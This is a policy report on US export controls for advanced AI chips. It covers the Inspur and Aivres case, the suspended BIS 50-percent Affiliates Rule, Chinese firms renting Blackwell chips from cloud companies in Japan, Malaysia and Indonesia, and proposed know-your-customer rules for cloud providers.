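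BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which applied for six weeks before the United States suspended it as part of a trade truce with China.

### What the 2023 listing covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Inspur Group for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to support China's military modernisation (*Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2023). The licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology.

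At the time, BIS used what it called a "legally distinct" standard. A company's listing covered its branches in the same country, even those that traded under another name. It did not cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, which needed their own listing. A seller to an unlisted subsidiary still needed a licence if the goods were meant for the listed parent.

Much of Inspur's business was in a subsidiary traded on the Chinese stock market. The subsidiary had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post, and the group was the world's third-largest supplier of data-centre servers. After the US added Inspur to its export blacklist, AMD told investors that it was seeking clarification of the rules. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* reports that chip companies had been trying to work out whether they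 had to stop supplying the subsidiaries.

On 25 March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List. It accused them of helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025).

| Company | Location | On the Entity List since | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Group | China | 2 March 2023 | Presumption of denial |
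| Inspur Electronic Information Industry, also called IEIT Systems | China | 25 March 2025 | Policy of denial |
| Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry | China | 25 March 2025 | Policy of denial |
| Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong) | Hong Kong | 25 March 2025 | Policy of denial |
| Inspur (HK) Electronics | Hong Kong | 25 March 2025 | Policy of denial |
| Inspur Software | China | 25 March 2025 | Policy of denial |
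| Inspur Taiwan | Taiwan | 25 March 2025 | Policy of denial |
| Aivres | United States | Not listed as of September 2026 | None needed to sell to it within the United States |

The subsidiaries face harsher terms than their parent because a policy of denial is stricter than a presumption of denial, which an applicant can try to overcome.

American technology may still be reaching IEIT. Hunterbrook Media found at least six newer versions of AMD firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, in server updates IEIT has posted since its listing, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026). This does not prove that AMD supplied the firmware, because IEIT could have obtained it from someone else.

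### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

IEIT used to sell servers in the United States through a wholly owned company called Inspur Systems. According to Asia Times, IEIT's half-year report in August 2023, five months after the group's listing, called the company Aivres Systems. The annual report published the following April did not mention Aivres or any other US operations. A New York Times investigation found that Aivres kept the same offices and staff, according to Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

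It is unclear who owns Aivres now. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held a stake of about a third, but summaries of the article disagree about which company the stake is in. Asia Times says it is in Aivres itself, while PC Gamer says it is in Aivres's parent. Some Chinese commentators claim, without citing an official announcement, that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, has taken full control.

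Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, according to the New York Times. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. The Wall Street Journal had earlier found, according to PC Gamer, that Aivres sold about 2,300 Blackwells to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million, or roughly $43,000 each. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 70,000 chips.

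The $5.6 billion is the value of Aivres's shipments to Southeast Asia. Free Press Journal's headline says all of it went to China, but the trade records do not establish that. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) gives a fuller summary of the investigation in *美國禁令爆大漏洞* (2026). Some of the buyers were data centres and cloud companies that served Alibaba and ByteDance. At the time, Alibaba and ByteDance could lawfully rent such chips abroad.

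Liberty Times also describes a supply route into China itself. The Chinese company Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, and over 1,500 of them had prices that matched those of advanced AI equipment. Maginfra has no visible ownership link to Inspur, but it is near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. This evidence is suggestive, but the prices don't show which chips the servers contained, and the former employees don't prove that Maginfra is part of Inspur. Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not answer the newspaper's questions. US officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, with no known result.

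The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may be unable to add Aivres to the Entity List, though press accounts often treat the company's absence from it as the loophole. BIS describes the 2018 law behind its powers as authorising a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is a US company. Nvidia also exports nothing when it sells chips to a company in California. When Aivres then ships servers abroad, the Entity List restricts the buyer, any intermediary, the recipient and the final user, but not the exporter.

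Aivres must follow the same rules as any other American exporter, including the headquarters test. The licence requirements that BIS added for four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026 directly affect its main market.

Nvidia has kept working with Aivres, naming it in May 2026 among more than 20 companies that would mass-produce servers with Nvidia's next generation of technology. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that the company does not support diversion, sells to well-known partners and works with them to ensure that sales comply with US export controls.

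### How the Affiliates Rule works

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) applies a listed party's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more". The rule covers owners on the Entity List, a list of military end users, and part of the Treasury's sanctions list.

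The rule applies when a listed company owns 50 percent or more of a business, so it covers an equal joint venture even if the listed company has no say in how the venture is run. Because the test is based on ownership rather than control, a business that is 45 percent owned by a listed company falls outside the rule even if that company chooses all its directors.

The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners, even if those owners are unrelated. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to their affiliate. The rule also applies in every foreign country. Before the rule, a Chinese company's listing did not cover its Malaysian sales office unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

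A significant minority stake held by a listed company does not trigger the rule, but BIS considers it a red flag, which means the seller has to look more carefully at where the goods will go. Other close ties to a listed company, such as shared directors, are also red flags. BIS can still list a company in which listed parties own less than half.

Many companies do not publish their owners, so the rule also covers stakes of unknown size. A seller that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it must apply for a licence as if the customer were listed, unless a licence exception is available. The application must name the listed owner, describe the seller's research and explain why that research did not establish the size of the stake. If BIS finds that the stake is below 50 percent, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required.

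Liability is strict, so selling without a licence to a company half owned by a listed party is a violation even if the seller did not know about that owner. BIS considers the seller's knowledge only when it sets the penalty.

Affiliates that think the rule treats them unfairly can ask the government committee that manages the Entity List for an exclusion. The committee can also exempt all the affiliates of a particular listed company.

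### The Treasury rule it copies

BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US financial sanctions. OFAC has long treated a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own half or more of it, and it adds their stakes together. BIS based its guidance on a document that OFAC published in August 2014.

OFAC's rule freezes a covered company's property in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with the company. BIS's Affiliates Rule only requires a licence, and only for goods, software and technology under the EAR, so an American bank could lend to a covered company, provided the loan did not help it to break export law. But the Affiliates Rule reaches further than OFAC's in applying to foreign sellers, such as a Malaysian reseller of American chips.

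Unlike the OFAC rule it was modeled on, the Affiliates Rule also applies only to foreign companies. OFAC's rule can freeze the assets of a company in California if a sanctioned party owns half of it. The Affiliates Rule would not apply to Aivres, a US company, even if Inspur owned all of it.

### Five ownership structures

In these examples, Alpha and Beta are on the Entity List, and the other companies are foreign and unlisted. The main provision is section 744.11(a)(1) of the EAR, as the rule amended it.

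Alpha owns 80 percent of a server company in Malaysia, and a local investor owns the other 20 percent. The rule applies to this subsidiary because section 744.11(a)(1) requires only 50 percent ownership.

Suppose Alpha, a listed company, owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a data centre. Alpha is entitled to only 30 percent of the data centre's profits, but the rule covers both the holding company and the data centre. Under section 744.11(a)(1), a company restricted because of its owners counts as a restricted owner itself, so its whole stake in the next company counts. The same method can also help a listed owner. If Alpha owned 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the data centre, the rule would cover neither company, even though Alpha's share of the profits would rise to 49 percent.

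If two companies on the Entity List, Alpha and Beta, own 35 percent and 15 percent of a joint venture, the 50 percent rule applies because section 744.11(a)(1) counts their stakes "in aggregate". BIS uses these percentages in its own example, where Alpha faces a presumption of denial and Beta gets case-by-case review. The joint venture gets Alpha's stricter terms, and would even if the stakes were reversed. If the joint venture owned half of another company, the rule would cover that company too.

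If an unlisted parent owns all of Alpha, a listed company, and all of a cloud company, the rule does not apply to the cloud company, because Alpha owns none of it. Section 744.11(a)(1) extends from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its parent or sister companies. However, the rule's guidelines call for sellers to be careful with parents of listed companies (Supplement No. 8 to part 744, paragraph (c)). Inspur could not have used this structure simply by moving a foreign subsidiary from IEIT to another part of the group, because the group's top company is itself listed.

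Alpha owns all of a server company and sells 51 percent to an investor, keeping 49 percent. Once the sale is complete, section 744.11(a)(1) no longer applies, though paragraph (c) of the guidelines still advises caution and warns that BIS may list such a company later. But if Beta owns half of the investor, the investor's 51 percent also counts, and the rule still covers the server company. A seller that knows about Alpha's stake but cannot establish how much listed parties own in total needs a licence.

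Aivres most resembles the last example, if the reports that Inspur owns a third of it are right. It would fall outside the rule both because Inspur owns less than half of it and because it is an American company.

### The suspension

The rule took effect with a temporary licence for some transactions, mainly those in allied countries or involving joint ventures with American or allied partners. Ten days later, on 9 October 2025, China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, which many electronics and weapons manufacturers need.

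President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, announced the rule's suspension in a Fox Business interview on 30 October. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, noted with some surprise that the announcement came from him, since BIS had issued the rule. China suspended its October restrictions in return, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

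On 10 November 2025, BIS formally suspended the rule for one year. The suspension covers affiliates of all listed parties, including those with no connection to China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). It also brought back the "legally distinct" standard (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

The rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026. American and Chinese officials held an eighth round of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). BIS then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported the extension as a reprieve for the trade truce.

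China responded with short extensions of its own. On 9 November, it extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US organisations by two months, a move that Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to the September talks. It did the same for 11 US organisations on a separate blacklist.

In the most recent step, on 24 November, China extended its suspension of a near-ban on exports to the United States of items related to gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). These metals are used in chips and other electronics.

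The Affiliates Rule will return in January unless BIS acts again. It could return in a different form, because BIS has said it will consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking.

### Can an ownership rule keep up?

BIS's main argument for the rule is that a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than the government can list it. To list a company, BIS has to identify it, gather evidence against it, win a majority vote of an interagency committee and publish a rule. BIS didn't list Inspur's largest subsidiary, a well-known, publicly traded company, until two years after it listed the parent, and a new, obscure subsidiary would be harder to find.

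Politics can delay a listing further. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). An ownership rule applies to a new subsidiary from its first day without another vote. But the suspension of the 50 percent rule shows that politics can also stop an ownership rule for every affiliate at once.

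A listed company can also sell shares in an affiliate to get below the threshold. This is a bigger sacrifice than changing a name, since a genuine sale gives away profits and perhaps control. The company gives up much less if the buyer is a friendly company or secretly holds the shares for it. BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. A threshold of 25 percent would cover a foreign company in Aivres's position, but it would also restrict many businesses in which a listed company is only an investor.

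The Affiliates Rule adds less to the controls on the fastest AI chips than its breadth suggests, because the headquarters test already covers buyers whose ultimate parent is in China, listed or not. BIS repeated this in May 2026 guidance. The rule matters more for goods the test does not cover, such as ordinary server processors and slower GPUs, and for joint ventures whose ultimate parent is outside China.

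### The cost to sellers

Many sellers object that they cannot tell who owns their customers. Private companies in some countries publish little about their shareholders, and what they publish may be out of date. Before the rule, a seller could check a customer's name against the government's combined screening list. BIS acknowledges that this list no longer includes every company subject to Entity List restrictions under the rule. Another ArentFox Schiff alert, *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, calls the duty to investigate customers' ownership "eye-popping".

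BIS replies that companies should already be doing this research to comply with OFAC's rule and can buy ownership data from commercial services. This answer is reasonable for a large chip maker with a compliance department, but less convincing for a small distributor. A small distributor may never have had a customer with a sanctioned owner but could easily have several with owners on the Entity List. Commercial data also does not help if the real owner has concealed its stake behind another party, and the seller remains liable for mistakes.

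BIS expects the rule to produce 245 more licence applications and 35 more requests for exclusion a year. It estimates that an application takes 29.4 minutes and a request takes 15 hours, so the extra paperwork comes to about 645 hours a year. That total is tiny for the whole economy, but it excludes the time companies spend researching customers only to find that no licence is needed. The low number of applications may mean that BIS expects most sellers to give up a sale when they find a listed owner, since BIS would probably refuse the licence.

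### Chinese retaliation

The rare-earth restrictions of October 2025 are the best evidence that the rule could hurt the United States more than it helps. Such restrictions can stop factories that have nothing to do with AI. China introduced them soon after the rule and suspended them when the United States suspended the rule. Dibble describes the two suspensions as an exchange in *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended for One Year*.

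However, China was using export controls against the United States before the Affiliates Rule existed. Its measure on gallium and germanium dates from 2024, and it put the 16 US organisations on its control list in April 2025. Dropping the rule would remove one reason for China to cut off supplies, but not its ability to do so. It would also remove something American negotiators have been able to offer in return.

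Extending the suspension two months at a time is awkward for companies that want to comply. Egan and colleagues advise them to use the pause to find out who owns their customers, because the rule has broad support in both American parties and may return. Companies that follow this advice do most of the work of complying now, while listed companies can use the same time to reduce their stakes in subsidiaries to 49 percent.

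## Chinese developers renting chips in other countries

The headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule restrict the companies that receive chips, but a Chinese developer that rents computing power from a cloud company in Japan or Malaysia receives none. It sends its data and programs over a network and gets the results back. Until November 2026, lawyers generally regarded this as legal. Chinese companies arranged to use thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way, and ByteDance planned to add tens of thousands more.

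### Why BIS did not treat renting as an export

In an advisory opinion dated 13 January 2009, replying to a letter about cloud computing, BIS concluded that the service of providing computing power is not itself subject to the EAR (BIS 2009). The EAR apply when somebody ships or transmits goods, software or technology, and BIS reasoned that a company providing computing power sends its customer none of these. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and would not count as the exporter if a foreign customer sent its results abroad.

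BIS applied the same reasoning to online software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Customers of such a storefront run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. They send in data and get processed data back, so BIS found that the seller was not exporting software. Even foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a licence.

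Both opinions predate the controls on AI chips, but their reasoning still applied to them. A company that shipped H100s to a data centre in Osaka needed any licence the shipment required. Once the chips were lawfully there, renting them to a customer in Shanghai counted as a service rather than an export.

### The limits of the 2009 opinion

Software or technical help can still be an export if the provider sends it to the customer and it is not publicly available. The EAR also restrict some services directly. Americans and American companies need a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed that this applies to cloud computing, so an American cloud company could not knowingly rent servers to a missile designer in one of those countries without a licence.

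This limit depended on what the provider knew. An operator that cannot see which programs its customers run, like the one described in the letter to BIS, will seldom know that a customer is designing a missile. The restriction also covers only Americans, so it did not directly bind a Japanese or Malaysian cloud company with no American staff.

BIS warned that its opinion relied on the facts in the letter and that different facts could lead to different obligations. The letter described shared pools of computers, in which software moves each job to whatever machine is free. But when a developer rents a whole cluster for three years, the provider knows exactly which chips the developer is using and may have bought them for that developer.

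### The May 2025 guidance

In a policy statement of 13 May, BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It listed three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in one of these countries
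- putting chips that a cloud company already has to this use
- providing support or services for such training, if the provider is American

A licence is needed only if the party involved has "knowledge" that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not need one. A general-purpose model is a harder case, because the same model can summarise customer complaints and intercepted messages. In *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard considers the statement especially relevant to foreign data centres with Chinese clients.

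BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rules. Being listed could hurt a cloud company that depends on regular deliveries of Nvidia chips more than a fine would.

BIS had considered in its 2009 opinion whether the provider sent anything to its customer, but in the 2025 guidance it considered whether the chips had a new user or use, which can happen without the chips being moved. The November 2026 rule applies this newer approach to large rentals by Chinese companies, whether or not the rentals have a military purpose.

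### Three reported rentals

Between November 2025 and March 2026, newspapers described three arrangements in which a Chinese company would use Blackwell chips that somebody else owned.

| Tenant | Chip owner | Site | Chips | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta, Indonesia | About 2,300 in 32 GB200 racks | Indosat paid about $100 million for the servers |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s in 500 systems (planned) | Hardware costing more than $2.5 billion |
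| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka, Japan, and Sydney, Australia | 15,000 B200s and B300s, mostly for Tencent | Contracts worth more than $1.2 billion |

INF Tech is a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. It rents servers from the telecoms company Indosat, which bought them from Aivres after securing INF Tech as a customer, according to PC Gamer's account of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. The chips are equivalent to roughly 5,300 H100s. If they ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips did when training V3, they could repeat that model's training in about three weeks.

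ByteDance's plan is much larger. Its 36,000 chips would provide about 83,000 H100-equivalents, four times the total in the minutes attributed to DeepSeek's founder. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* names Aivres as the supplier of these servers too. ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide, according to Reuters. It was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, The Decoder reports. Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so the order would have multiplied its business about 25 times. Nvidia had no objection and the US Commerce Department accepted the plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

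The chips Tencent rents belong to Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI data centres in 2024, Benzinga (2025) reports. In July 2025 Datasection agreed to spend $272 million on 5,000 B200s for the Osaka site. A three-year customer contract worth $406 million supported the purchase, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Fudzilla's *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals* (2025) puts the total value of Tencent's contracts with Datasection at more than $1.2 billion.

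If the $406 million pays for all 5,000 chips around the clock, the rent is about $3.09 per chip per hour. A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so the rent per unit of computing power is lower than the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. The rent would cover the price of the chips and leave $134 million for electricity, buildings, staff and interest. Datasection keeps the chips when the contract ends.

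Datasection announced the purchases and described its customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Unnamed people identified the customer as Tencent and told the Financial Times that it dealt with Datasection through a third party, according to Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm that Tencent was the customer. "I don't say yes; I don't say no," he told Barron's, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service* reports. If Tencent did use a third party, it might not appear on Datasection's list of direct customers.

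### Which arrangements already needed a licence

Before November 2026, how US export controls applied to a Chinese developer using chips abroad depended mainly on who owned the chips. The developer could rent them from an unrelated cloud company or from one that existed largely to serve it, or it could have its own foreign subsidiary buy them.

Renting chips from an unrelated cloud company in Japan, Malaysia or Indonesia generally required no licence, unless one of the parties knew of a prohibited weapons or military use. The cloud company could receive the chips without a licence as long as it passed the headquarters test. This was the usual view of the Indosat and Datasection deals.

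The same test applied to a cloud company set up for a single tenant. Having a Chinese company as its only customer did not by itself make the cloud company Chinese. But if its managers took instructions from the tenant's head office in Shenzhen, BIS could argue that the cloud company's real headquarters was there, and its suppliers would then have needed licences.

Singapore business filings show that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A loan from a Chinese company, even one that rents the borrower's chips, does not move the borrower's headquarters to China, but it would give a supplier good reason to ask who runs the borrower.

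A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary fails the headquarters test. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary had tried to buy the 36,000 chips itself, the seller would have needed a licence, even if the same engineers used them in the same building.

Some companies may have doubted that this was still the law. Morrison Foerster notes that when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left unclear which parts of the rule remained valid, including parts that restated older guidance. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that such sales still needed a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwells without licences, though Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been one.

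### The rush for capacity in November 2026

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was studying how Chinese developers lawfully rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

Before the government acted, Nvidia told overseas cloud companies in early November that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China, as Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Udinmwen (2026) quotes one reaction, "It will definitely hurt business," in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A cloud company with one large Chinese customer would have to find a lot of other business. If every chip earned the same rent, Aolani could keep renting 36,000 chips to ByteDance only if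 it also rented about 37,500 to customers from outside China.

On 12 November, three people told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules. According to AsiaOne, which carried the story, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, and some companies had asked data centre operators about reserving it. Smaller AI developers were thinking of approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. These discussions and inquiries do not show how much capacity anyone secured.

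The companies were worried about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate access to restricted technology over a network. The House of Representatives had passed it 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate had not acted. The companies feared that a scandal over the relationship between Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, would increase support for the bill. Traders in China were also stockpiling smuggled chips, and Downing puts the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million.

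BIS released its own rule within days of the Reuters report, without waiting for the bill, and the rule took effect on 19 November. A tenant would have gained little by signing a contract beforehand, because data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS's rule also cast doubt on rentals that companies had thought were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable".

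In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that a licence is already necessary to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China, or for companies with a parent there. BIS could argue that "for" covers a tenant as well as a buyer. On that reading, a server maker that sold racks to a foreign cloud company for a known Chinese customer needed a licence all along. Indosat's purchase would be an obvious target, since Indosat had its tenant before it bought the servers.

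The 2009 opinion would not necessarily protect such a sale. It concerned the service of providing computing power, whereas BIS would be objecting to the earlier shipment of chips. It also described shared machines, which differ greatly from a cluster bought for one tenant.

There are good reasons to doubt this reading, however. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing this kind of remote access. BIS itself calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing ones did not go as far. Its May 2025 guidance warned only about AI training for weapons or military-intelligence purposes, which would have made little sense if every shipment of advanced chips for a Chinese tenant already needed a licence. And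 if the Commerce Department did accept ByteDance's plan in March 2026, it would be awkward for BIS to argue that such plans had been unlawful.

The older view therefore seems stronger for ordinary cloud rentals. BIS has a better case where a supplier knew that one Chinese company would have exclusive use of the chips, particularly if that company had also arranged the purchase. Suppliers have more reason to worry than tenants do, because the suppliers shipped the chips.

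### The case for allowing rentals

Nvidia argues that the export rules were meant to let cloud companies build outside the restricted countries. Winning their business is "critical to maintain American technology leadership", it said in a statement quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. In the Osaka deal, $272 million of the tenant's $406 million would in effect pay for Nvidia hardware. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips also has less reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips.

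The revenue argument is weaker while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia could probably sell most of these chips to other buyers. It would become stronger if supply caught up with demand.

Rental also keeps the chips under the jurisdiction of a friendly government. If the law changes, a cloud company in Osaka can close a Chinese customer's account the same day, whereas nobody can recall a chip that is already in Shenzhen. A Chinese military laboratory would also have reason to avoid putting secret data on a foreign company's servers.

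### The case against

Closing a customer's account does not undo training already done. A trained model is a set of files, which the customer can copy to China and run on whatever chips it has there. The Chinese military could then use a model that a commercial company had trained abroad, without sending any secrets to the cloud provider.

If the purpose of the chip ban is to limit the computing power behind Chinese frontier models, 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia undermine it almost as much as they would in China. BIS (2026) took this view when it announced the new rule, which is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

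Being able to cut off a customer also helps only if the company renting out the chips knows who the customer is. Datasection's customer reportedly came through a third party, and BIS had told cloud companies in 2009 that they did not need to ask about nationality.

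## Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers and chip sellers

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies but never finalized it. Most checks on AI chips therefore come from export licence conditions, warnings to chip sellers and, since November 2026, the due diligence required by the rule on remote access.

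### The steps of a check

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' customer checks to cloud computing, and most of the steps below come from its list. The example customer is a Malaysian company that wants to rent 2,000 AI chips for six months.

The provider first confirms that the company exists, using its incorporation papers, registered address and tax number. This stops someone who has invented a company, but not someone using a shell company, which has genuine papers and little or no business of its own.

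Next the provider looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. A common US definition counts anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it. This step can reveal a Chinese owner behind a Malaysian company, but five owners with 20 percent each fall below the ownership threshold, and one person can secretly hold shares for another. In Megaspeed's case, the share register would have led to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. The control test might have led to Alice Huang, but only if the company had told the truth about her role.

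The provider then asks what the chips are for and compares the answer with the order. A customer that says it will only run a finished chatbot needs to explain why it wants all 2,000 chips in one tightly linked cluster. A reseller can truthfully answer that it will rent the chips to others, so the provider also has to ask who those renters are. Tencent, for example, reportedly got access to Datasection's chips through a third party.

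Screening names against government lists takes little time or money, but it finds only companies that are already listed. The US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

After the sale, the provider watches for changes such as a new owner, a much larger order, payment from an unfamiliar company or logins from an unexpected country. This is much easier for a cloud company than for a chip seller, which may have no contact with the customer after delivery. Customers can disguise where they log in from, and when they buy through a reseller, the provider sees only the reseller's payments.

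Finally, the provider keeps records and reports suspicious customers to the government. Records can help investigators discover that three apparently unrelated companies used the same telephone number or bank account. A false answer is also useful because it suggests that the customer knew it was breaking the rules. If a reseller kept no records, investigators cannot trace its customers.

Chip sellers do not have to take all these steps for every sale. BIS's general guidance allows an exporter to rely on what a customer says unless there are warning signs or a specific rule requires more. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs for AI chips, including a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is ordering.

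### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers were first proposed to stop foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for attacks and switching to new ones before investigators could identify them. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for foreign resellers to check customers too, and for reports on the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a single rule to carry out both orders.

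The rule would have applied to every American company that rents out computing infrastructure, including resellers. It defined infrastructure broadly, to include free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would have been exempt. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run equivalent customer checks, and an American provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have had 30 days to stop doing business with that reseller.

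The proposal did not cover foreign companies that rent out their own chips. Indosat and Datasection, for example, would have had no new duty to check INF Tech or Tencent.

Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses it used to access the account. They would have had to collect the same details for beneficial owners, identified by the 25 percent and substantial-control tests. Because a provider cannot know in advance who is foreign, it would have collected these details from everyone but verified them only for foreign customers and owners.

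Each provider could design its own procedure, as long as it gave the provider a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. A provider that could not verify a customer might refuse the account, or monitor it while trying again and close it if the customer still could not be verified. Each provider would have kept its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certified its programme to the Commerce Department every year.

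Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The exemption would not have covered the reports on AI training.

### Reports on large training runs

An American provider would have had 15 days to report a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The duty would have applied only if the provider had "knowledge" of such a deal, a term defined much as it is in export law. The provider would have had to name the customer and its owners, estimate the number of computing operations, and give the start and end dates. It would also have had to describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft, including any security breaches in the previous four years.

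The Bureau of Industry and Security gave an example that resembles the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. In it, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train such a model. The government would then have learned about computing power that the developer received from an investor instead of buying.

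BIS planned to define a large model later. Until it did, Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with minimum requirements for the cluster. DeepSeek-V3 fell far below that. A common approximation is six operations for each active parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

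6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation set as the threshold. If DeepSeek had trained it on an American cloud, the provider would have had nothing to report unless BIS had chosen a much lower threshold.
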